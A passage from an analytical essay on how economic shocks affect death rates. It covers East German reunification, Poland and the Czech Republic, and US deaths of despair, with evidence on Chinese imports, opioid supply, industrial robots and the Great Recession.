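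The harm looks more lasting when these men are compared with West German men. Vogt and Vaupel (2015), in *The importance of regional availability of health care for old age survival*, calculated how many years people could expect to live between birth and 65. From 1989 to 1991, East German men fell a further 0.7 years behind West German men on this measure. Outside the university towns they later recovered somewhat, but stayed about half a year behind. Their death rates eventually fell, but West German men's were falling too.

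### Cars, hearts and livers

Many East Germans got their first car, or their first fast one, in 1990 and drove it on poor roads. Among men aged 15 to 24, the death rate from traffic accidents nearly doubled in a year, from 32 to 63 per 100,000. That increase accounted for more than four fifths of the rise in their overall death rate. Clark, Wildner and Bergmann (2000) found that the extra road deaths were especially common among young men driving in the countryside, and that deaths from falls and suicide did not rise similarly.

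More men in their fifties also died of heart attacks, which cars can't explain. *Health Convergence Between East and West Germany* (Grigoriev and Pechholdová, 2017) breaks down the 0.9 years of life expectancy that men lost in 1990 by cause of death. Accidents and other external causes accounted for 0.42 years, heart disease for 0.27 and digestive diseases, which include cirrhosis of the liver, for 0.15.

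East German cirrhosis figures are hard to interpret. Officials had considered cirrhosis a politically embarrassing cause of death and kept the true numbers in a secret archive, and in October 1990 the East adopted West German rules for recording causes of death. Grigoriev and Pechholdová recovered the archived records and concluded that at least half of the increase in deaths from digestive diseases in 1990 and 1991 was real. Yet consumption of spirits fell from 15.5 litres a head in 1989 to 12 in 1993 (apparently litres of spirits, not of pure alcohol). Perhaps a minority drank much more while most people drank less, or the deaths reflected drinking in earlier years.

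Riphahn and Zimmermann blame stress and economic uncertainty for much of the rise. In a household survey, they found that people under economic strain were less satisfied with their health. That doesn't show that strain killed them, and the timing fits their explanation poorly. Deaths rose most in 1990, before most of the job losses, and men's life expectancy recovered in 1991 and 1992 as the jobs disappeared. Women's unemployment rate in 1992 was almost 20 per cent, nearly twice the men's, but their death rates were falling.

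Job loss or the fear of it can't be the whole explanation, because women had at least as much reason to be afraid as men, and men's suicide rate did not rise in 1990. Fear may still explain the heart attacks, since it comes before dismissal and 1990 may have been the year of greatest uncertainty.

### Why older people began to live longer

In 1990, life expectancy was 3.4 years lower in East Germany than in West Germany for men and 2.8 years lower for women. By 2013, the gap had narrowed to 1.2 years for men and closed for women, mostly because fewer older East Germans were dying of heart disease and stroke. Researchers have tried to determine whether medical care or pensions brought about this decline in deaths.

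East German hospitals were badly equipped for heart patients. In 1990 they carried out 13 angioplasties (operations to widen blocked heart arteries) per million people, compared with 527 in the West. By 1999 the rate was 1,612 in the East and 2,106 in the West.

Vogt and Vaupel had no regional records of treatment, so they used an indirect test. Modern equipment reached the university hospitals first. If it saved lives, older people's life expectancy should have caught up with the West sooner in university towns than elsewhere, and it did. Men over 65 in these towns had reached the West German average by 1995, while those in the rest of East Germany were still 0.4 years short of it in 2007.

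The advantage was modest for men and almost absent for women. After the Wall fell, men over 65 gained 4.7 years in the university towns and 3.9 elsewhere, while women gained 4.5 and 4.4. Earlier access to medicine in some towns could explain much of the difference among men, but the comparison does little to explain why women everywhere gained more than four years. If modern treatment soon reached the other districts too, the comparison would understate its benefit. Vogt and Vaupel also concede that the improvement began before most East Germans could get state-of-the-art care, at a time when pensions and living standards were rising.

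Vogt and Kluge (2015) estimated in *Can public spending reduce mortality disparities* that each extra euro for East German pensions and health care added about three hours of life expectancy. Spending on health care had 2.5 times as much effect per euro as pensions, according to the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research's *Three hours of life per euro* (2014). Annual spending on social insurance rose from about €2,100 to €5,100 per person by 2000. At three hours per euro, the extra €3,000 would add about a year of life, roughly a quarter of the total gain of nearly four years. This calculation is rough because the three-hour estimate is for people over 65, who receive most of the money.

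It is hard to attribute the improvement to spending because much else changed in the same decade. East Germans began to eat more fruit and vegetables, and the air became cleaner as old industrial plants closed. Cornia thinks less pollution may have reduced deaths from lung disease across the former communist countries. Vogt and Vaupel did not measure pollution, so their comparison can't separate its effects from those of medicine.

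Life expectancy in East Germany was already rising slowly in the 1980s, and Grigoriev and Pechholdová conclude that reunification accelerated this improvement. They point out that life expectancy also rose in Poland and the Czech Republic, with far less investment. The investment probably sped up East Germany's recovery, especially for older people, but some recovery was likely without it.

### What the transfers didn't prevent

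East Germany's total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have at current birth rates, halved from 1.52 in 1990 to 0.75 in 1994. Marriages fell from 7.9 per 1,000 people in 1989 to 3.1 in 1993. Many couples were presumably delaying children, as was common in the West, but birth rates didn't return to roughly their old level until about 2010. Divorces fell by more than three quarters between 1989 and 1992, partly because West German law required a year's separation before a divorce. Broken marriages are therefore unlikely to explain the deaths of 1990.

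Life satisfaction in East Germany dropped sharply after 1990. It recovered during the decade as household incomes rose, but even at its highest point in the recovery, in 1999, it was slightly lower than just before reunification. The gap with the West later narrowed mainly because West Germans became less satisfied.

The political effects lasted even longer. London cites a 2024 study by Kim Leonie Kellermann, which found that East Germans who had lost their jobs were less trusting and less interested in politics than other East Germans. They also identified less with mainstream democratic parties, in some cases 30 years after reunification. In the 2024 European elections, the far-right Alternative for Germany came first in the former East with almost 30 per cent of the vote. Kellermann's comparison is better evidence about job loss than the election result, because people voted for the party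 for many reasons and it also has supporters in the West. But people who lost their jobs may also have differed from their neighbours in other ways that affected their politics.

London infers that income support can prevent a mortality crisis but can't replace the status and purpose that work provides. Both claims are plausible. However, London goes too far in writing that East Germany had no increase in deaths of despair, the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton's term for deaths from suicide, drug overdose and alcohol. Suicides did not increase in 1990, but deaths from cirrhosis and alcohol abuse did.

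### Poland and the Czech Republic

Poland is a good check on how much the transfers achieved, because no richer country paid its pensions. Its crisis was also brief, and about as severe as East Germany's. Nolte, Shkolnikov and McKee (2000), in *Changing mortality patterns in East and West Germany and Poland. II*, found that men's life expectancy fell by almost a year in both East Germany and Poland between 1988–89 and 1990–91. Cornia counts about 30,000 excess deaths in Poland in 1990 and 1991, after which deaths declined.

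The recoveries were less alike. Over about five years in the mid-1990s, life expectancy rose by 2.4 years for East German men and 2.0 for Polish men, but by 2.3 years for East German women and only 1.2 for Polish women. Most of the women's gain came from lower death rates after age 65, which fits the idea that western pensions and hospitals mainly helped the old. They seem to have made less difference to men of working age, whose falling death rates produced most of the men's improvement in both countries.

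The Czech Republic did better at first than East Germany or Poland, with life expectancy rising steadily from 1990. *Between 'Pioneers' of the Cardiovascular Revolution and Its 'Late Followers'* (Fihel and Pechholdová, 2017) reports that between 1991 and 2013 life expectancy rose by 6.9 years for Czech men and 7.1 for Polish men, and by 5.4 years for Czech women and 5.8 for Polish women. Heart and circulatory disease accounted for more than half of the improvement in both countries.

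The Czech Republic and Poland had very different labour markets. Czech unemployment stayed at around 3 or 4 per cent until 1996. Polish unemployment was high throughout the 1990s and peaked at 20 per cent in 2002, but life expectancy there kept rising. Both governments collected enough tax to maintain most of the social services they had inherited and to introduce unemployment benefits, retraining and public jobs. Poland also let many older workers retire early. These measures may have protected people, but nobody has isolated their effect on Polish or Czech deaths with a study like the comparison of towns in Hungary.

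Heart patients also got better treatment, as doctors made more use of modern drugs and surgery. Between 1990 and 1995, health spending per person rose by about two thirds in the Czech Republic and by two fifths in Poland. Nolte, Scholz and colleagues (2002), in *The contribution of medical care to changing life expectancy*, examined deaths that timely treatment can prevent. They linked changes in health care to longer lives in Poland during the 1990s, but to a lesser extent than in East Germany.

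Diet may have mattered more. When the Polish government stopped holding down food prices, meat and dairy products became relatively expensive. Cornia cites research that attributes much of the fall in heart deaths among Polish men after 1992 to a 60 per cent drop in butter consumption and a 25 per cent drop in consumption of animal fat. If this is right, shock therapy saved some lives by making butter more expensive. Fihel and Pechholdová caution that diet, smoking and drinking affect the heart only gradually. But surveys had found heart risks falling in both countries as early as the 1980s, so these changes had some time to take effect.

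### Does speed itself kill?

Rapid reform was neither sufficient nor necessary for a lasting mortality crisis. Poland reformed rapidly and had about two years of worse mortality, followed by a long improvement. East Germany changed faster than any of the other countries, replacing its currency overnight and its government within a year, yet its men had recovered most of their lost life expectancy by 1992. Belarus reformed slowly, and its death rates rose for much longer.

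Even so, sudden change may well have caused the short rise in deaths in Poland and East Germany, and a slower programme might have avoided some of it. Rapid change could also be dangerous when combined with other problems, such as a collapsing state or very heavy drinking. Poland's experience doesn't rule this out, because its state kept functioning.

It also matters which changes were fast. Poland freed prices almost at once but took many years to sell its large state firms, so its record fits the view that rapid privatisation raised deaths elsewhere. The Czech Republic is harder to reconcile with that view because it privatised quickly through vouchers. But few Czechs were out of work for long, so the Czech record doesn't show that rapid privatisation with mass unemployment would have been harmless.

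Researchers disagree about whether these countries reformed quickly. Fihel and Pechholdová describe Czech and Polish reform as rapid and radical, while Cornia presents both countries as models of a realistic pace. Cornia's advice to combine reform with strong labour-market programmes, law and order, and health care is sensible on other grounds. But the advice on pace would be circular if a country's reforms counted as well paced only because few people died.

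The countries' economies also differed in how distorted they were before reform. Cornia describes a measure of this distortion that adds together excessive military spending, surplus heavy industry and artificial trade with other communist states. It was about 4 per cent of national income for Hungary and Slovenia, 41 per cent for Russia and around 70 per cent for the Baltic states. Countries with more surplus industry had more to close, which probably explains part of Central Europe's advantage. It can't explain all of it, because men in the Baltic states lost less life expectancy than Russian men even though their economies were more distorted.

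Poles and Czechs also drank differently from Russians. Alcohol consumption in Poland rose from about 8 litres a head in 1988 to 11 in 1991. Russian consumption rose by a similar amount, but it started from a higher level and involved more binge drinking. During the 1990s and 2000s Poles also moved from spirits to beer, which Czechs had mostly drunk all along.

Existing improvements in health could hide some harm. Suppose a country's death rate would have fallen by 10 per cent over five years, but economic upheaval reduces the fall to 6 per cent. This would not look like a crisis, even though some people would have died who would otherwise have lived. Heart disease was already declining among Czech women in the late 1980s, so some deaths of this kind may not show up in the Czech figures.

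East Germany is the hardest case to generalise from. Along with the money, it received West Germany's courts, currency, health insurance and civil service within about a year. Most countries have no larger, richer state willing to take them over. East Germany's experience also doesn't show whether the same payments would have protected people as well if their own government had been failing.

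## Chinese imports, industrial robots and drug deaths in the United States

The United States has had nothing as severe as Russia's crisis, but after about 2010 life expectancy kept rising for Americans with a four-year college degree, while for everyone else it stopped rising and then fell. In *The Great Divide*, a set of slides, Case and Deaton (2025) call Eastern Europe after the Soviet collapse the only precedent for such a split.

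They blame the long decline of working-class jobs and of the way of life that went with them, while their critics blame a surge in the supply of dangerous drugs. The debate resembles the Russian one over vodka and the economy, but American researchers have better local data and can use some accidents of policy as natural experiments.

### Deaths of despair

Case and Deaton found in 2015 that the death rate of middle-aged white Americans had risen. According to *The Great Divide* (Case and Deaton, 2021), the rate for those aged 45 to 54 rose by 34 per 100,000 between 1999 and 2013. Deaths of despair (suicide, drug poisoning and alcoholic liver disease) rose by 37 per 100,000, enough to account for the whole increase.

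The rise depended heavily on education. The table shows age-adjusted deaths per 100,000 people aged 25 to 84, from Case and Deaton (2023), *Accounting for the Widening Mortality Gap between American Adults*.

| Cause | Degree, 1992 | Degree, 2019 | No degree, 1992 | No degree, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 2 | 7 | 6 | 45 |
| Suicide | 13 | 11 | 16 | 22 |
| Alcohol | 11 | 11 | 21 | 28 |
| All three | 26 | 29 | 43 | 95 |

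During the first two years of the pandemic, the total rose by another 37 per 100,000 among people without a degree and by only 3 among graduates. A 25-year-old graduate could expect to live 2.6 years longer than a non-graduate in 1992, 6.3 years longer in 2019 and 8.5 years longer in 2021.

Rising college completion can't be the main reason the gap in death rates between Americans with and without a degree has widened. It may have left those without a degree a more disadvantaged group than they used to be, but Case and Deaton compared people born in different years and found that the gap widened even between generations with the same share of graduates.

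Deaths of despair account for only about a fifth of the gap's growth between 1992 and 2019. Cancer and heart disease together account for a third, because deaths from both fell faster among graduates. But without the increase in deaths of despair, life expectancy among people without a degree would hardly have fallen between 2010 and the pandemic.

Overdose deaths kept rising until August 2023, when they peaked at an annual rate of 112,418, and then fell 40 per cent to about 66,900 in the year to April 2026 (Dasgupta, 2026, *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths*). Relative to population, that is still about three times the 1999 rate. For the other two causes, *Despair is Not Hopelessness* gives about 50,000 suicides and 48,000 alcohol-related deaths in 2023.

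### The case for despair

Case and Deaton argue that Americans without a degree lost much more than wages. Good jobs had given them a sense of belonging and some prospect of promotion. As these jobs disappeared, fewer people married or went to church, more had children outside marriage, and unions and other sources of working-class influence weakened. Some people turned to drugs or alcohol for relief, and some killed themselves.

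They also blame American health insurance. An employer's policy for a family cost $21,342 in 2020, or $10.67 for each hour of a full-time job, whatever the worker earned. This makes low-paid workers expensive to employ. Other rich countries pay for health care differently and give more help to working-age adults, and most of them have few deaths of despair.

No national survey measures despair, so the evidence for it is indirect. The suicide rate among people aged 25 to 74 rose by 36 per cent between 1999 and 2019. The share of adults with a painful health condition rose from 33 per cent in 1997–98 to 41 per cent in 2013–14. Among people without a degree, the share who said their mental health had been bad on each of the past 30 days rose from 4 to 8 per cent between 1993 and 2019. Among graduates, it rose from 2 to 3 per cent.

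The economists David Cutler and Edward Glaeser concluded from some of the same data that pain and despair were high but had barely changed. They relied partly on surveys of life satisfaction, several of which show no trend. Case and Deaton reply that life satisfaction is a poor measure of despair because it doesn't match suicide rates across countries, age groups or races. Case and Deaton seem to be right that distress increased among people without a degree, but that doesn't show that job losses caused the increase or that distress caused most of the overdoses.

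The pattern by race fits poorly with the argument that job loss drove these deaths. Deaths of despair began to rise among Black and Hispanic Americans without a degree only in the 2010s, when their drug deaths more than doubled in six years. *Qualitative evidence for the determinants of deaths of despair* reports that these deaths are now more common among Black Americans than white ones, and most common among Native Americans. Black workers had lost many factory jobs decades earlier, so a change in the drug supply explains the timing better than job loss does. Supporters of the despair account can answer that crack cocaine spread through Black neighbourhoods in the 1980s, after those losses. If so, job loss may have made people vulnerable, but the drugs for sale at the time determined how many died.

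### Places that competed with Chinese imports

Trade with China let researchers test whether job losses caused deaths, because it hit some places harder than others for reasons unrelated to health. Chinese goods had for years entered the United States at ordinary low tariffs, but the government had to renew this treatment annually, and without renewal tariffs would have jumped to the much higher rates of 1930. In 2000 Congress agreed to make the low rates permanent, which made it safer for firms to move production to China.

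In *Trade Liberalization and Mortality*, Pierce and Schott (2020) measured each county's exposure to a potential tariff increase. For every industry, they took the difference between the actual tariff on Chinese goods and the tariff that would have applied if the lower rates had not been renewed. They then averaged these differences across the county's industries, weighting each industry by its share of the county's workers. If a tenth of a county's workers made furniture, the potential tariff increase on furniture was 40 percentage points, and nobody else worked in an affected industry, the county's exposure would be 4 percentage points.

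Pierce and Schott compared how death rates changed after 2000 in more and less exposed counties. The annual rate of deaths of despair rose by 2 to 3 more per 100,000 people in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. The increase was concentrated among white people, especially white men, who had held a large share of the lost manufacturing jobs.

That estimate is modest compared with the rise in deaths of despair among all adults aged 25 to 84, which was roughly 30 per 100,000 between 1992 and 2019. But it covers only the difference between two fairly ordinary counties, and only an effect of one shock, whereas Case and Deaton describe a decline that began around 1970.

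In *When Work Disappears*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2019) studied the same competition between 1990 and 2014 across commuting zones, which are groups of counties that approximate local labour markets. They measured each zone's exposure by the growth of Chinese imports in the industries it specialised in. These imports might also have risen because American demand changed, so they used China's exports to other rich countries to isolate the part of the increase that came from China's own growth.

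"When Work Disappears" focuses on marriage, and separates job losses in industries that mostly employed men from those in industries that mostly employed women. Where men's jobs disappeared, fewer young people married, fewer had children, and a larger share of children lived in poverty with a single parent. Deaths among young men also rose relative to deaths among young women. These findings support the family part of the despair argument better than the Russian evidence on divorce does, because the shock came from abroad.

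Looser comparisons give larger estimates. *Decomposing County-Level Working-Age Mortality Trends in the United States* compares changes in county conditions with changes in working-age deaths between 1999–2001 and 2015–2017. The decline of manufacturing predicted 15 more deaths per 100,000 in rural Tennessee, and rising unemployment predicted 31 more in rural South Carolina. But worsening health can also put people out of work, and these estimates don't rule that out.

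### When a car plant closes

A car assembly plant often supports a whole area, and its closure has a clear date. *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality* (Venkataramani, Bair and colleagues, 2020) compared 112 manufacturing counties near such plants from 1999 to 2016. A plant closed in 29 of them. Penn LDI, the health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania where Venkataramani works, describes the increase in overdose deaths after closures as particularly large among white men.

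Five years after a closure, opioid deaths among adults aged 18 to 65 were about 85 per cent higher than if the county had followed the same trend as the others. The increase was 8.6 deaths per 100,000 a year, several times the effect of the tariff change.

Part of this may be a coincidence of timing. Many plants closed around the recession of 2008, and fentanyl, a synthetic opioid far stronger than heroin, began to spread about five years later. It reached the Midwest and the East well before the West. If counties that lost plants were also more likely to be in the places fentanyl reached first, some fentanyl deaths would be wrongly counted as effects of the closures. But the closures may also have left more people using opioids when fentanyl arrived. It is hard to distinguish these explanations by comparing closure dates.

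### The case for drug supply

The rival account begins in 1996, when Purdue Pharma introduced OxyContin, a strong opioid painkiller, and marketed it heavily to doctors. *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2022) provides an unusually good test of the drug's effects. Five states (California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas) required doctors to prescribe such drugs on triplicate forms, with one copy going to the state. Purdue's internal documents, made public in lawsuits, show that the company expected doctors in those states to avoid OxyContin and so marketed it less there.

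In the years after the launch, OxyContin distribution in these states was less than half the level elsewhere. The five states had more overdose deaths than the others before 1996 but fewer soon afterwards, and their death rates grew more slowly for twenty years, long after most had dropped the forms. Alpert and colleagues calculate that the other states would have had more than a third fewer overdose deaths between 1996 and 2017 if they had started with the same rules.

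Economic despair does not easily explain this result. The states had adopted the forms decades earlier for unrelated reasons, and two of them, Illinois and New York, lost a great deal of industry. There are only five such states, including the country's most populous, but the reversal of the earlier pattern is striking.

The later stages of the opioid epidemic also followed changes in supply. In 2010 Purdue made OxyContin harder to crush and inject. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) found that heroin deaths then rose most in the states where people had misused OxyContin most. Dealers began selling fentanyl widely in about 2013, and deaths rose again.

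In *Drivers of the Fatal Drug Epidemic* (2019), Christopher Ruhm tested the economic explanation by comparing changes in counties' economic conditions from 1999 to 2015 with changes in their drug deaths. Deaths rose more where the economy did worse, but in his preferred estimates economic change explained less than a tenth of the rise, and a small amount of remaining bias could have accounted for even that. He also found that the groups at greatest risk changed as the main drug changed, with younger men dying in much larger numbers once heroin and fentanyl took over. For despair to explain this pattern, it would have had to shift between age groups at the same times as the main drug changed.

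Ruhm's result is strong evidence against the view that a weak local economy was the main cause of the overdose epidemic. It is weaker evidence against Case and Deaton's broader argument, because much of the decline they describe happened before 1999 and a comparison of counties misses anything that affected the whole country.

Case and Deaton also accept most of the supply account. In their 2021 paper, they say pain and despair created a baseline demand for opioids, but drug companies and the politicians who protected them caused the escalation. They add that opioid epidemics have often struck societies in trouble. Many American soldiers used heroin heavily in Vietnam, yet few stayed addicted after returning to ordinary life. These examples make their view plausible, although Case and Deaton chose them after the fact.

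### Did job loss and drugs multiply each other?

Cheap opioids were for sale to everyone, but drug deaths rose much more among people without a degree. The rate among graduates rose from 2 to 7 per 100,000, or about 3.5-fold. The same proportional increase would have taken the rate among people without a degree from 6 to about 21, but it reached 45. This calculation is rough because the numbers are small, but even the rounding that gives the highest expected rate raises it only to about 33. Something made people without a degree more vulnerable to the same supply of drugs.

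Lost work may be part of the explanation. But people without a degree also do more physical jobs, which cause more pain and so lead to more prescriptions, and Purdue had a strong incentive to concentrate on places where doctors already prescribed a lot. Once addiction is common in a town, it also spreads through friends and relatives. The calculation shows that supply alone is not a sufficient explanation, but it does not show that unemployment accounts for the rest.

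Opioid supply is an even weaker explanation for the other two causes of death, suicide and alcohol. Between 1992 and 2019, these deaths together rose by 13 per 100,000 among people without a degree and fell slightly among graduates. *Mediating role of psychological distress and alcohol use in socioeconomic disparities* notes that cheaper alcohol might have contributed. But graduates could buy it too. The despair account therefore fits suicide and alcohol deaths, which make up a quarter of the rise across all three causes, better than it fits overdoses.

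If job loss and opioid supply multiply each other's effects, job losses should kill more people where opioids are plentiful. The best direct test comes from research on robots. *Economic Opportunity, Drug Overdose Mortality, and Disability*, a working paper by Venkataramani, Bair and O'Brien, reported larger effects of automation in states with lower rates of opioid prescribing. The published article found some evidence of the opposite. The published result makes more sense, but it shouldn't carry much weight because the direction of the finding changed between versions.

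A revival of hope can't explain most of the decline in drug deaths since 2023, because working-class jobs, marriages and incomes have not improved by anything like 40 per cent in three years. Jennings (2026), in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*, lists the explanations that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, has suggested: wider access to the overdose-reversal drug naloxone, more addiction treatment, and changes in the drugs themselves. The CDC hasn't estimated how much each contributed.

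Regional differences suggest that changes in the drugs themselves affected the number of deaths. Tanz, Whitley and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations in Urine*, tracked the amount of fentanyl in the urine of people in addiction treatment. In the South it fell by 65 per cent between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2026. In the West it fell by 59 per cent up to the third quarter of 2024, then more than tripled, ending about 50 per cent above its starting level. Dealers in the West had switched from counterfeit pills to powder, which is usually stronger. Several western states had more overdose deaths from late 2024, even as the national total fell. Jennings counted 430 counties where deaths rose in the year to March 2026, including several neighbouring counties in Arizona and New Mexico.

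Dasgupta is wary of any single explanation. Overdose deaths in most states peaked before the national peak in 2023, many in 2020 or 2021. He cites an estimate that up to 49 per cent of the increase in overdose deaths in 2020 could be due to the pandemic and its restrictions. Changes in the fentanyl supply would not explain why homicides rose and fell at about the same time as overdoses, but isolation and disrupted services could have worsened both.

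On the whole, the evidence suggests that the supply of drugs determined the epidemic's timing and most of its size, while job losses helped determine who died and where. As with alcohol in Russia, the harm from losing a job probably depended on which drugs were available nearby.

### Robots and deaths in middle age

Robots are a closer parallel to AI than trade is, because they do the work in the same factory with fewer people instead of moving it abroad. *Death by Robots?* (O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani, 2022) estimated how industrial robots affected American death rates between 1993 and 2007. It built on a measure of exposure to robots by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which weights the growth of robots in each industry by how many people in an area worked in that industry beforehand. An area that made cars therefore counts as much more exposed than one that made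 clothes.

An American industry might buy robots because it is struggling, and its workers might be in poor health for the same reason. To avoid this problem, the researchers used the growth in robot use in the same industries in Europe, which reflects improvements in technology more than conditions in any American town.

Penn LDI reports that each additional robot per 1,000 workers led to about 8 more deaths per 100,000 men aged 45 to 54 and 4 more per 100,000 women of that age. The United States added roughly one robot per 1,000 workers over the period, so these figures also approximate the average effect. In 2000, about 540 of every 100,000 men and 310 of every 100,000 women in this age group died. Robots therefore raised the death rate by a little over 1 per cent for both sexes, although the increase in deaths per 100,000 was twice as large for men.

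The additional deaths came from overdoses, suicide, homicide and heart disease, in different combinations by age and sex. In the working paper, overdose deaths rose among both men and women, and most among men aged 30 to 54 in manufacturing counties, who also had more suicides. Automation could account for 12 per cent of the national rise in overdose deaths between 1993 and 2007. The Center for Retirement Research's *Automation of Jobs Fuels Overdose Deaths* puts the share of the rise that automation could explain in manufacturing counties at nearly one in five for men and one in ten for women.

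The 12 per cent estimate is closer to Ruhm's than the tone of the debate suggests. He attributed less than a tenth of a larger and later rise to economic change of all kinds, and each estimate leaves about nine tenths of the rise it covers to other causes.

The robot study's data stop in 2007, before fentanyl spread, so it avoids the main weakness of the car plant study. But OxyContin arrived in the middle of the period and could still confound the results. The effect also seems large relative to the job losses. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered an area's employment-to-population ratio by about 0.4 percentage points compared with other areas. *Trading Goods for Lives* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Shi, 2026) estimates that trade raised mortality by about 1.5 per cent for each percentage point of lost employment. Robots appear to have raised mortality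 among middle-aged men by a similar amount with less than half the job losses.

The trade figure covers all ages, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Robots also lowered wages for people who kept their jobs, which may have done some of the harm. The estimate may also include the effects of other problems in car-making areas, since the car industry bought more robots than any other.

Automation also led more people to apply for disability benefits. It could account for 12 per cent of the rise in applications to the main insurance programme between 2000 and 2007, and 22 per cent of the rise for the programme for poor people. Most of the additional applicants were denied benefits. Some presumably applied because they had no other income, but others may have been ill without meeting the strict rules.

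### Why the state mattered

The same number of robots caused fewer suicides and overdose deaths among middle-aged men in states where unemployment insurance was more generous and where Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, covered more. The effects of automation were larger in states with low minimum wages or "right-to-work" laws, which stop unions from requiring the workers they represent to pay fees.

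This makes sense because unemployment pay gives people time to find a decent job, and Medicaid covers those who lose their employer's insurance. The Center for Retirement Research adds that generous states used some of their Medicaid money for drug treatment, which could prevent overdoses directly. The working paper also found fewer overdose deaths for the same exposure in counties with more graduates and stronger community ties. Stuckler and colleagues had found a similar pattern for membership of clubs and unions in post-communist countries.

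But states didn't adopt these policies at random. California and New York, which have broad Medicaid programmes and no right-to-work laws, were also among the five states whose triplicate forms had kept OxyContin out. Some of the apparent protection from the safety net could therefore have come from drug regulation, although Texas weakens this explanation because it had the same forms and a much thinner safety net. States with one of these policies also tend to have the others, so it is difficult to tell which of them helped. The results are encouraging about income support and health insurance, but they don't show how many deaths a particular increase in benefits would prevent.

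### Safer factories, and Germany

Robots also take over dangerous and exhausting work. ITIF (2025), an American technology think tank, summarises research from Sapienza University of Rome on 15 manufacturing industries in 18 European countries between 2011 and 2019. A 10 per cent increase in robots per worker was associated with 1.96 per cent fewer injuries and 0.07 per cent fewer deaths at work. The researchers' article in Social Europe, *Robots Boost Workplace Safety, But Only in High-tech and Well-protected Economies*, attributes these reductions to the automation of hazardous tasks, better equipment and the training that came with it.

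In the United States between 2005 and 2011, an increase of 1.3 robots per 1,000 workers reduced injuries by about 1.2 a year per 100 full-time workers. But the most severe injuries didn't become rarer, and by another measure fatal accidents rose slightly as robots spread.

VoxChina's *Robots as Guardians* reports that almost all of the fall in injuries in China came from existing jobs becoming safer, not from there being fewer workers to injure. However, *Industrial robots and worker health in China* found that mental health got worse among factory workers aged 20 to 35 and 45 to 60 in places that adopted more robots. Robots can make a job physically safer while making workers more worried about losing it.

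These gains do not offset the deaths that O'Brien and colleagues found, because their figures count deaths from every cause and so already account for any lives saved at work. There were also few lives to save, since injuries at work kill only about 5,000 Americans a year. Most office work is even safer, so software that replaced it would bring almost none of this benefit.

Germany has more robots per worker than the United States, but German workers more exposed to robots did less physically demanding work and reported fewer disabilities. Their mental health and satisfaction with life did not clearly change. In the United States, areas with more robots had more mental health problems and more deaths from drugs and alcohol.

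The workers' circumstances probably explain some of the difference. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues found in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021) that robots reduced manufacturing employment in Germany but that new service jobs made up for it. Many workers moved to different tasks with the same employer, and firms adjusted largely by hiring fewer young people. Germans who did lose a job kept their health insurance, and German doctors had never prescribed opioids the way American doctors did. Any of these could have protected people. The German findings also concern health and satisfaction rather than deaths, and they mostly describe people who were still in work, so they provide little evidence about the young Germans whom the factories never hired.

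## NAFTA, mass layoffs and the Great Recession: job losses with opposite effects on deaths

Workers who lose their jobs in mass layoffs die sooner than similar workers who keep theirs. Yet death rates fall in most recessions in rich countries, when far more people are out of work. Amy Finkelstein, an economist at MIT, has studied both patterns. Her slides, *Great Recessions, Killer Trade Deals* (Finkelstein 2026), reproduce an email in which the Harvard economist Jason Furman joked that, by her account, free trade, which he favours, kills people, while financial crises save them.

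### People who lose their jobs

Comparing the death rates of people with and without jobs reveals little about whether job loss affects mortality, because illness or heavy drinking can itself lead to job loss. Researchers reduce this problem by studying mass layoffs and plant closures, in which employers dismiss healthy and sick workers together.

Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter (2009) used official records to follow men in Pennsylvania, mostly manufacturing workers, who lost their jobs in mass layoffs between 1980 and 1986 after years with the same employer. According to Finkelstein and colleagues, the study found that losing a job raised these men's odds of dying by 7 to 17 per cent over the next few decades. For a man with a 1 in 100 chance of dying in a given year, the chance would rise to between 1.07 and 1.17 in 100.

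Martin Browning and Eskil Heinesen (2012) also found higher mortality among men who lost their jobs in Denmark, as did Hans Bloemen and colleagues (2018) in the Netherlands. Danish and Dutch workers keep their health cover when they lose a job, so losing an employer's insurance can't be the whole explanation. A more recent study found the same pattern in Brazil.

All of these studies concern men. Because they compare one worker with another, they miss any harm to retired people, children or people who are still employed.

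### Fewer deaths in the Great Recession

Christopher Ruhm showed in 2000 that American death rates in the 1970s and 1980s tended to fall where unemployment rose. Other researchers found the same pattern in Canada, Germany, Spain and France, although the link weakened in the United States over the next two decades. The Mercatus Center's *Recessions Affect Mortality* cites Ruhm's estimate that the United States would have had 40,000 more deaths in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic if unemployment had not risen.

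The Great Recession of 2007–09 was much deeper than most recessions. In a 2023 survey of more than 300 experts, half predicted that it had raised American mortality and 27 per cent that it had lowered it.

Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues (2025), in *Lives versus Livelihoods*, compared death rates in 741 commuting zones from 2003 to 2016. Between 2007 and 2009, unemployment rose by 2.9 percentage points in the least affected quarter of zones and by 6.7 in the worst affected quarter. The two groups had almost the same death rate in 2003, and by 2006 the rate was slightly higher in the zones that would be worst affected. From 2007 the death rate in those zones fell below the rate in the least affected zones, and it was still lower in 2016.

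Each percentage point that the Great Recession added to local unemployment lowered age-adjusted mortality by 0.5 per cent. Unemployment rose by about 4.6 points on average, which implies a 2.3 per cent fall in annual mortality, about as much as American mortality normally improves in two years. The estimated effect lasted at least ten years, but the evidence is stronger for the first three. The estimate for 2007 to 2009 is fairly precise, while the estimate for 2010 to 2016 is slightly larger but much less certain, and its 95 per cent interval just includes zero.

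The table shows how much the death rate changed in 2007–09 for each extra point of unemployment.

| Group or cause of death | Change in death rate |
|---|---|
| Everyone, all causes | −0.50% |
| Heart and circulatory disease | −0.65% |
| Cancer | +0.02% |
| People with a high school diploma or less | −0.80% |
| People with more education | +0.01% |

The result for cancer is a useful check on whether a depressed town's death rate fell only because people had left and the population figures had missed it. If so, the cancer death rate should have appeared to fall as well.

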